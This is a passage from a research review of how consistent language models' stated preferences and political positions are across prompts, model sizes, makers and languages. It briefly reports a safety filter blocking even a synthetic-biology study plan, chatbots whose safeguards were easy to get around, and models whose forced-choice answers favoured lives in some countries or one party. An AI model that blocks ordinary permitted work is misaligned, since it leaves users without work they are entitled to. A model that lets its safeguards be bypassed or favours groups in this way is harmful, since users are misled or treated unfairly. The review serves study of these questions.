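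Using a model as a judge adds the judge's own sensitivity to its prompt, which *JudgeSense* (2026) argues researchers should measure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that one judge's agreement with the reference scores varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures but by more than 5 points across prompt formats. On hard questions, the effect of format reversed when both the judge and the model being graded were different. These judges had to evaluate quality, which is much harder than identifying which option a model chose, so a judge should add little error to a survey of opinions.

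### Answers that a survey forces

Most surveys of models require them to choose an answer from a list, which some models refuse to do. Nguyen and Ahmad told their models to reply with a value and no reasoning. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, which was built for Arabic speakers but questioned in English, always refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these refusals because counting them as answers that never vary would have made the models that refused most look the most reliable. As a result, the comparison is missing some of the questions on which cultures differ most.

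In their long survey, Lopez-Sola and colleagues discarded any reply from which they couldn't read a choice and asked again, up to eight times. Their figure of 13% self-disagreement therefore covers only replies in the required form, and a model that sometimes hedged and sometimes chose would appear more consistent than it was. Forcing a choice can also hide how readily a model would decline in other circumstances. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions when each was asked on its own, but declined all 42 when a 60-message conversation with a copy of itself was still in context, saying that it should not pretend to be certain about contested questions.

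Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also raise its noise ratio. AceGPT-7B had refused the original question on the importance of God, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked all twelve models about "the role of God" instead. That version had a median noise ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. When they returned to the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

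## Do larger models answer more consistently?

Larger models usually answer more consistently, but how much more depends on whether a researcher measures noise between runs, sensitivity to format or coherence across items. A larger model could do better on one of these measures and no better on the others.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the strongest case that consistency grows with size. They tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Their 23 models, 18 open-weight and five proprietary, were mostly from 2023 and 2024.

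### From paired choices to a ranking

The researchers showed a model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They repeated this twenty times for each pair, ten times in each order, and pooled the answers. If a model chose a kayak over a horse nine times out of ten when the kayak came first, and five times out of ten when it came second, its preference for the kayak would be 70%. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected about 9,000 to test, favoring outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

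The researchers then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher ones. Their version predicts that the model will choose outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ with probability

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that utility from one choice to the next, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the predicted probability of choosing the outcome with the higher average is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. The test is whether the fitted averages and variances predict the model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fitting.

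Mazeika and colleagues describe their results as effects of scale, but their main graphs order the models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, so they strictly concern capability. More capable models were more decisive, meaning that a larger share of their twenty answers went to the same outcome. The accuracy of the fitted utilities also rose with MMLU accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that flips a coin. GPT-4o gave 90.3% of its answers to the favoured outcome, and its utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices. The figures for the coin were 58.7% and 50.3%. (The first is above 50% because twenty coin flips rarely split evenly.)

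### A cycle among three outcomes

A utility function can't represent a cycle, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In this made-up example, a model chooses between a kayak, a horse and a cloud storage account, two at a time, and answers each question twenty times:

| Choice | Times chosen when listed first | Times chosen when listed second | Total |
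|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Horse over storage account | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 13 of 20 |
| Storage account over kayak | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 12 of 20 |

The first two rows require the kayak to have a higher utility than the storage account, and the third requires the opposite, so any assignment of utilities will get at least one of the three majorities wrong. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers to the three questions are cycles, so coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

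Some of that fall follows from the rise in decisiveness. Suppose a model ranks the kayak first, the horse second and the storage account third, and each single answer agrees with this ranking with the same probability. Three single answers will form a cycle 24% of the time if that probability is 60%, 9% if it is 90%, and 1% if it is 99%, even though the ranking stays the same. But a model with firm preferences that were random from pair to pair would still produce cycles in a quarter of cases, so the largest models' choices must follow something close to a ranking.

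### Is answering "A" both times a sign of indifference?

GPT-4o answered A when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always picking the same letter when the prompt doesn't allow indifference as an answer. As further evidence, they show that utilities fit many models' choices much better when the choices are averaged over both orders.

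A bias towards a letter would produce both results. Suppose a model adds 1 to the utility of the outcome labelled A and then picks the higher total. If two outcomes differ by 0.5, it picks A in either order, but if they differ by 2, it picks the better outcome in either order, as GPT-4o did when the sum of money was much larger or smaller. Averaging cancels the bonus and improves the fit, but the model still has a small preference between the closer pair, which the bias hides. The evidence shows that an order effect on some pairs is compatible with real preferences on others, but it doesn't establish what it means when a model picks the same letter in both orders.

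Because of the averaging, a model that always answers A counts as 50% decisive. The rise in decisiveness therefore reflects both less noise between runs and less sensitivity to order. The fitted ranking also describes an average over two formats, while a user sees only one.

### Does the coherence carry over to other questions?

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, reworded the request, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The rankings of outcomes correlated strongly across these versions. But the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show whether robustness grows with size, and every version forced a choice between two outcomes. The list also includes outcomes as different in value as an asteroid impact and a gift of $500,000, so the correlation can stay high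 even when outcomes of similar value change places.

Removing the forced choice can change the results. One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o implicitly values lives in some countries more than lives in others. On questions of this kind, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a hierarchy of countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option, but more uniform scores with a five-point scale that had one. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a definite rank, and coherent answers don't show that the preference matters. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies choices between tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes, cites work that found only moderate coherence in such choices. These results fit with Hung's finding that most of the model-by-item effect in welfare preferences depended on the question format.

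Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable (their instructions give the example of a generator that ranges from poor to excellent). They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, twenty times each. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often, so a sequence of seven win rates passed only if it never fell.

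| GPT-5.4 version | Sequences that passed, reasoning off | Sequences that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in this family, and reasoning improved it more than using a larger model did. Without reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4 also did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which passed 60.0% of the time. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the more desirable one 97.3% of the time on average.

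The pass rate counts even a drop from 50% to 48% as a failure, so a little noise can fail a sequence that otherwise rises steadily. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its win rate never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 76.0% of the time without reasoning and 80.1% with it, but whose average win rates were notably flat. A less strict measure, which scores how closely each sequence matches the best-fitting one that never reverses direction, averaged 0.93 out of 1 across all models, so their preferences mostly move in the right direction. GPT-5.4 Mini also beat the standard GPT-5.4 on this measure, so the strictness of the pass rate doesn't explain the lack of a size trend.

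### One ranking or several?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that a fitted utility function treats any leftover inconsistency as random variation. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared every pair within each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In the last task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

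Their test looks for a subtler failure than a cycle. If a model chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item requires

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. A model that picks the kayak over the horse 70% of the time, and the horse over the storage account 70% of the time, should pick the kayak over the storage account at least 70% of the time. All seven models violated this condition more than chance would allow, even when Chawla and colleagues fixed the prompt wording and the order of the options.

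This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their utility function lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The function predicts that the model chooses the first over the second 63% of the time, the second over the third 92% of the time, and the first over the third only 74% of the time. These probabilities break the condition even though the outcomes have a single ranking. But no such function can produce a cycle in the underlying probabilities, so it can't explain the pattern among the athlete, the executive and the old woman if further runs confirm it. The two studies also used different items. People in a moral dilemma are much harder to rank than an asteroid impact and a kayak, so violations should be more common among them.

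Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several rankings, each coherent on its own. They estimated an effective number of rankings, which is one when a single ranking has all the weight. This number showed no clear relationship with model size. For the moral dilemmas, it was one for Google's Gemma 4 31B and about two for the smaller and older Gemma 3 12B. For jokes, it was about three for Gemma 4 and one for Gemma 3. A high number may not always reflect competing values. Olmo 3 7B's was nearly five for city populations, which have only one correct ranking, so partial knowledge is a more likely explanation.

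### Coherence without individuality

A perfectly coherent ranking need not be distinctive. In the terms of the equation for ratings, the utility that model $j$ gives outcome $i$ is roughly a consensus plus a departure:

$$\mu_{ij} = c_i + d_{ij}$$

If every $d_{ij}$ were zero, every model could pass the tests for cycles and fit, but their rankings wouldn't distinguish them. Many of the 500 outcomes have an obvious order. A weak model may choose inconsistently because it doesn't understand some outcomes, and understanding them better would make its choices more coherent without giving it values of its own.

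*Utility Engineering* reports that more capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence and tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Lower noise would explain part of this similarity, because random errors make two estimated rankings look less alike even if the true rankings match. Still, coherence and similarity rose together, which suggests that much of the coherence comes from preferences that the models share. To measure the coherence of a model's own tendencies directly, one could subtract the other models' average utility for each outcome from that model's utility and check whether the remainder still predicts its held-out choices.

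### Personality scores in 250 different orders

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025). They gave models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders, at temperature 0, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. Larger models' answers to the same item varied less, but the standard deviation exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters.

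The order of the items could affect the answers only because the earlier items were still in the context. It would have had no effect if each item had been given in a fresh run. The experiment therefore measured sensitivity to context, not noise between runs. *Utility Engineering* avoided this sensitivity by asking each question in a fresh context.

A model has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3 if it gives the same answer nine times out of ten and an answer one point higher the tenth time. Variation of this size seems too small to support Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Averaging over many items would reduce the variation, though perhaps not by much if one early answer shifts all the later ones. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement with size may be partly an artefact. Larger models gave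 more extreme and more socially desirable answers, and an answer near the end of the scale has less room to vary.

Adding paraphrases of the items to the reordering significantly increased variability in the four models above 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. This difference could arise even if large models are no more sensitive to wording, because the same sensitivity adds more to the standard deviation when reordering alone produces less variation. For example, suppose reordering alone gives a standard deviation of 0.8 in a small model and 0.3 in a large one, and paraphrasing independently contributes 0.3 in both. The totals are then 0.85 and 0.42, an increase of 0.05 for the small model and 0.12 for the large one.

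With paraphrased items, including the earlier questions and answers in the context made the smaller models' answers more variable and the four largest models' answers less variable. This may be because larger models are better at keeping their answers consistent with earlier ones. That would be useful in a long conversation, but it would make a questionnaire given in a single conversation look more reliable than separate runs would.

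Reasoning step by step made answers more variable. In tests at temperature 0.6, variability rose with the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and was higher with reasoning than without it in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. The GPT-OSS models and most of the Qwen3 models also tended to become more confident in each answer, as measured by the probability of the chosen answer, even though their answers differed more. Tosato and colleagues attribute the variability to the model writing a different justification each time, which leads to different ratings.

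This and the GPT-5.4 results, where reasoning made preferences more coherent, could both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Reasoning could plausibly add noise between runs while helping a model treat related items alike. But it doesn't always help a model do that. When Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on in the GLM-4.5 hybrid model, the model's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

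### Steadier exam results

*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) found that larger models were more consistent when answering multiple-choice questions as a persona. Five models answered about 5,000 questions as each of 41 personas, such as a biologist or an old person, under 48 combinations of prompt format and temperature. The average difference in accuracy between two combinations fell from 3.7 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 3.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 6.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.0 at 7 billion and 1.6 at 14 billion. Question format caused more instability than temperature did.

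Guerra-Solano and Li also took the questions that each model answered correctly at least once, and counted how many it failed to answer correctly under at least one of the 48 combinations. The share was over 98% for the two smallest models and 52.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. The test is demanding, since a model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each attempt would still miss at least once on 38% of questions. It also favours models that have learned more of the answers, because they are less likely to change them. Llama 3.2 1B was right only 35% of the time, so many of its correct answers were probably guesses. The advantage of having learned the answers may not apply to questions of taste or opinion, which have no correct answer.

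### What else changes with size

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than its number of parameters. *Utility Engineering* tests Llama 2 models from 2023 alongside Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o from 2024, which had newer training data and different post-training. A trend across these models could come from size, training data or post-training. Consistency can also depend on the model's family. *Stick to your Role!* (2024), an early study of the values models expressed while playing characters, found the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families more stable than Llama 2 and Phi.

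Results from recent small models further weaken the link with size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the paired-choice method on seven newer models, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 93.6% of held-out choices for Qwen3.5 9B and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Either the effect of size levels off once a model understands the questions, or better training has let small models catch up. Other measures never depended much on size. Response bias on questionnaires fell only weakly with model size, and the apparent size trend in base models' census answers disappeared once researchers randomised the order of the options.

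Models within one family are easier to compare because they usually share a release date and much of their training data. But developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this *distillation* may be why GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the standard version. Developers may also adjust post-training for each size. Even with identical training, the larger model would probably understand the questions better, so its steadier answers could come from better understanding instead of firmer preferences. To separate the two, researchers would need to train several sizes on the same data with the same post-training, then compare their answers only on items that all of them have been shown to understand.

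## Do a model's size, maker and language change the positions it takes?

A larger model may answer more consistently than a smaller one but take the same positions. Most research on whether size changes a model's positions is about politics, and the results conflict.

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest effect of size. The study tested seven open-weight models, in German and in English translation, on the Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz that a German public agency publishes before elections to show voters which parties they agree with. They answered yes, neutral or no to each of its 38 statements, such as "A general speed limit should apply on all highways." The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Mistral 7B, and two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1.

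The researchers coded yes, neutral and no as 0, 1 and 2. If $A_s$ is a party's answer to statement $s$ and $B_s$ is the model's, their agreement over $N$ statements is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\,|A_s - B_s|\right)$$

so identical answers count as 1, opposite answers as 0, and neutral against yes or no as a half. The researchers then imagined a parliament in which the five main Bundestag parties hold seats in proportion to their agreement with the model. Each party has a position based on where it sits, from −1 for Die Linke on the left, through −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens and 0.5 for the CDU/CSU, to 1 for the AfD on the right. The model's score is the average position of all the seats.

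In English, for example, Llama 3 70B agreed 79% with Die Linke, 70% with the SPD, 70% with the Greens, 38% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the AfD. Its score is (−79 − 35 + 0 + 19 + 25) / 282, or about 25% to the left. Averaged over both languages, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9% to the left, those with 32 billion 14%, and those with 70 billion 22%.

### What the German scores can support

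A model can score near zero without holding centrist views. A model that answers "neutral" to everything agrees 50% with any party that takes a definite position on every statement, and a model that answers at random does too, on average. Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to 35 of the 38 English statements, and its average score, calculated from the published agreement figures, is only about 4%. Without Mistral, the small models would average about 12% instead of 9%, which would close more than half of the gap between them and the 32-billion-parameter models.

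Comparisons within a family are more convincing. By the same calculation, the score rises from about 11% to 19% from the smaller Llama 2 model to the larger, and from about 13% to 24% for Llama 3. Neutral answers can't explain the rise for Llama 3 in English, because neither size gave any. The smaller model may still have misunderstood more of the statements, which would also pull its score towards zero.

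Seven models tested with essentially one prompt are also weak evidence of a trend. If a model reverses its answer to one statement that divides the three parties on the left from the two on the right, its agreement with each party changes by 1/38, or 2.6 points, and its score changes by almost 3 points. About two reversed answers would therefore account for the gap between 9% and 14%. Translating the statements moved a model's score up or down by 3.5 points on average, and the researchers didn't test how much rewording the prompt would move it.

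Exler and colleagues also conclude that a model's country of origin has no significant influence, because the American Simplescaling S1 scored within 2 points of the Chinese DeepSeek R1. They don't name the base models, but both models are probably fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. If so, the test compared two ways of post-training one Chinese base model, and it can't show whether an American base model would have answered differently.

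### Thirty prompts and little effect of size

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, varied the prompt far more and found that model size had little effect. They gave 89 statements to eleven models from the Llama, Falcon, Mistral and GPT families. Some came from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The others came from two academic surveys, the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

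Each statement had three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. Each version was introduced in ten ways, making 30 prompts per statement. Running each prompt three times gave 88,110 answers in total. Nine of the ten introductions let the model write freely, and a classifier labelled the text as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded about a third of the data because the classifier's confidence was too low.

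For the left-wing statements, they subtracted the share that a model disagreed with from the share it agreed with, and called the result $B_{\text{left}}$. They did the same for the right-wing statements. The total score is

$$\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a $B_{\text{left}}$ of 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its $B_{\text{right}}$ is −0.3 and its total is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so the reversals do the work that reverse-keyed items do on a personality questionnaire.

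No model was clearly on the right. In all three open-weight families, the post-trained models were further left than their base models. The larger post-trained Llama and Falcon models scored close to the smaller ones. The base models averaged around zero, but their individual scores varied widely. Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when asked to give its opinion on a statement and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond" to it.

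The study compared a narrower range of sizes than Exler and colleagues did. Its Llama assistants had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and its Falcon assistants had 7 and 40 billion. Llama 2's German score rose by about 8 points between 7 and 70 billion. If that rise were spread evenly over the logarithm of size, only about 2 of the 8 points would fall between 7 and 13 billion, a difference that would be easy to miss. This explanation works less well for Falcon, because its two sizes were further apart.

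### How the instrument can create a trend

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used newer models and more prompts, and did find a shift with size. In all three model families they tested, the larger models gave more left-wing and more libertarian answers in most languages. They gave the Political Compass Test to seven post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models in 14 languages and worded the request accompanying each statement in eleven ways.

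However, the test had no reversed statements and no neutral option. A model had to choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. This makes it hard to separate a stronger lean from a clearer expression of the same lean. Suppose a model gives its settled answer to a share $q$ of the statements and answers the rest at random, and random answers average zero. If its settled answers alone would score $L$, its expected score is

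$$qL$$

If $L$ is −6, a small model with a $q$ of 0.5 would score −3 and a large one with a $q$ of 0.9 would score −5.4. The large model would appear much more left-wing, even though both had the same settled answers. The census questions had the reverse problem, because small models' preference for the letter A made their answers look more decided than they were.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Aya Expanse 8B's positions lay near the centre and spread over several quadrants of the compass, while nearly all of the 32-billion-parameter model's clustered tightly on the libertarian left. But random answers can't explain why the smaller model was firmly on the authoritarian right in Turkish. That result might come from a tendency to agree, since the statements weren't balanced, or from different views in the Turkish training text.

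Larger models are less biased under another definition of bias. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) showed each model 60 answers that a Swiss member of parliament had given to a voting quiz and had it predict the same politician's answer to one more question. They tested 192 politicians and seven target questions, and defined bias as the model's average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. The average absolute bias of the Llama 3.1 assistants was 28.7 points at 8 billion parameters, 9.4 at 70 billion and 5.0 at 405 billion.

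The larger models also predicted individual answers more accurately, up from 64% to 89%. Their lower bias therefore reflects skill at inferring someone else's politics from 60 examples. A model could do this perfectly and still give left-wing answers when asked for its own opinion.

| Study | Sizes compared (parameters) | What the models did | Larger models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exler and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Answered yes, neutral or no to 38 statements | Further left |
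| Faulborn and colleagues | 7 to 40 billion | Mostly wrote freely about 89 statements and their reversals | About the same |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 8 to 70 billion | Chose one of four options for 62 statements | Further left and more libertarian |
| Haller and colleagues | 8 to 405 billion | Predicted politicians' answers | Closer to the politicians' answers |

The evidence suggests that models' answers shift with size on tests that force a choice, at least within the Llama, Qwen and Aya families. It is still unclear whether the larger models have different positions or express similar ones more clearly. Giving Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B the free-text prompts and reversed statements would help to settle this. The result might not extend to current commercial models, whose makers rarely disclose their size. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also argues that multiple-choice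 tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow slice of how people use models.

### Which values cluster by maker?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for differences between makers by giving models requests in which two good principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had extracted from conversations with Claude. For each pair, three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, wrote a user request that made the values hard to reconcile, as well as versions in which the user already favoured one side. After the researchers removed refusals and failures, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

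In one scenario, models were asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, a choice that pits social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude Opus 4 described a range of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and a second step matched each model's response to that range. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

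The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4 which values each model expressed distinctively in the high-disagreement scenarios, and sorted these into 26 categories. The Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional or technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Business effectiveness, personal growth, and social equity showed no clear pattern by maker, although some models expressed one of these values 4.5 times as often as others.

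The patterns for Anthropic and OpenAI are decent evidence of a maker's influence, because each appears across five of the company's models. The study tested only one model each from Google and xAI, so a difference between Gemini and Claude could be specific to that version of Gemini. The researchers also selected scenarios on which models disagreed, which exaggerates how much models differ on ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their starting list favours values that Claude expresses, and that they mostly used Claude models as judges.

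Models from one maker can also disagree sharply. The researchers found more than 9,000 scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by at least three points on the seven-point scale. They attribute such differences on biological topics mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic runs alongside Opus 4. The filter blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which a user would see as caution by the model itself.

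### Political differences between commercial models

Recent political tests also show large differences between models from different makers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The models differ partly in whether they take sides at all, which a quiz that requires an answer would hide. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer its political quizzes, while the other five chatbots' safeguards were easy to get around.

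The most extreme contrast comes from a test on the 2026 US midterm elections. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time and GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

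The two models answered this request very differently, but these figures don't show that their political views are nearly opposite. The forced choice may have exaggerated a slight lean. Both models also searched the web first, and Grok's results often included conservative sources, so some of the difference may come from the search. OpenAI responded that the test, which used its developer interface, doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

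A maker's earlier models are also an unreliable guide to its next one. In one of the stress-test scenarios from 2025, an undecided voter demanded a one-sided recommendation for president, and Grok 4 recommended the Democrat Kamala Harris. This is the opposite of what the midterm figures for Grok 4.7 would suggest, though a single answer is weak evidence of how Grok 4 usually responded. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to a similar spread among OpenAI's models. On a website that tracks models' Political Compass scores, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all the models, and the older GPT-4o was one of the most moderate.

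### Chinese models on China

Chinese models are a useful test of a maker's influence because Chinese companies must follow content rules on political topics. Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to current Chinese, American and other models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI. The models answered in their own words. A response counted as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and mixed answers counted as zero.

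Chinese models expressed the Chinese government's positions, but less uniformly than their reputation suggests. GLM-5.3 Flash, from a Chinese company, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and said that international organisations, journalists and researchers had documented this extensively. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated the Chinese government's account of events. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. Their lean appeared mainly in what they wrote, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed most of it.

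Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for Chinese models. The gap between a Chinese model and an American one therefore depends on the language of the questions. Answers also differed slightly between Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

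One explanation is that a model infers from the language what kind of answer its audience expects. Ozerov tested this by telling models that a company in a particular country was using them. Some answered the same questions more favourably to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. This supports the explanation, but language could also affect answers because training texts in Chinese contain different claims.

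Format also changed the results, sometimes substantially. When the models had to answer yes or no, they more often reasoned about which response was expected in the test. When Chinese models ran inside programs designed for coding agents, they typically refused less and leaned less towards China. Some groups have fine-tuned Qwen models to reduce this lean, with partial success. These versions reflect the influence of two makers, so a label such as "Chinese" or "American" doesn't describe them well.

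### How much does the prompting language matter?

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, estimated the effects of language and model together. They prompted eleven models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests.

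Software converted each passage into an embedding. For each combination, the researchers fitted a statistical model that separated the passages for the position from those against it, then used it to score the neutral passages from −1 (against) to 1 (for). The *neutral point* is the average of these scores. A neutral point of 0.3 for climate policy in Greek would mean that a model's supposedly neutral passages in Greek resembled its arguments for the policy more than its arguments against it.

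Differences between combinations made up 12% of the total variance. Within that 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no single correction for, say, Thai would work across subjects. The average of ten models' results predicted the eleventh model's results with a correlation of 0.61, so much of the language effect is shared by the models and does little to distinguish one from another.

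A reader's choice of language may not affect the politics of a text five times as much as the choice of model, because the method measures each model's neutral point relative to the arguments that the same model wrote. This removes some differences between models by design. Suppose an outside scale runs from −10 on the left to 10 on the right. On immigration, one model's opposing arguments lie at −6 and 2, and its neutral passages lie at −2. Another model's arguments lie at −2 and 6, and its neutral passages lie at 2. The method finds no difference between them because both neutral points are exactly halfway between the model's two sides, even though the second model's neutral passages are four points further right.

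On a second measure in the same study, results depended more on the model. A judge model compared passages for and against each position and found unequal treatment in 14.5% of pairs. This varied about as much between models as between topics. Even so, all eleven models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and unequal treatment usually favoured the side that supported the policy.

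Translation is another possible source of the language effect. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a translation that was slightly too strong could shift them all in the same direction. To judge how much this might matter, the researchers measured the effect of using a near-synonym in the prompt, such as "regarding" instead of "about". After a correction for sampling noise, changing this word moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. The language effect is larger than the synonym effect, but not by enough to rule out translation as part of the cause. A second, independent translation would be a better test.

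The remaining 88% of the variance was between passages that shared a model, language and topic but came from differently worded prompts. This variance was just as large at temperature 0, so random sampling isn't the main reason for it. Some of it is probably error in scoring single passages, since the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. So one passage from one prompt is a poor guide to a model's position in any language.

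Gurgurov and colleagues also found significant differences between languages in every model they tested, with English usually among the most left-wing and libertarian. For Aya Expanse, the number of language pairs that differed significantly on the social axis rose from 28 of 91 at 8 billion parameters to 53 at 32 billion, even though the larger model's positions were closer together. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more distinct political positions in each language. Less variation between prompts would also raise the number of significant pairs, because it makes small differences between languages easier to detect.

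### One box or two?

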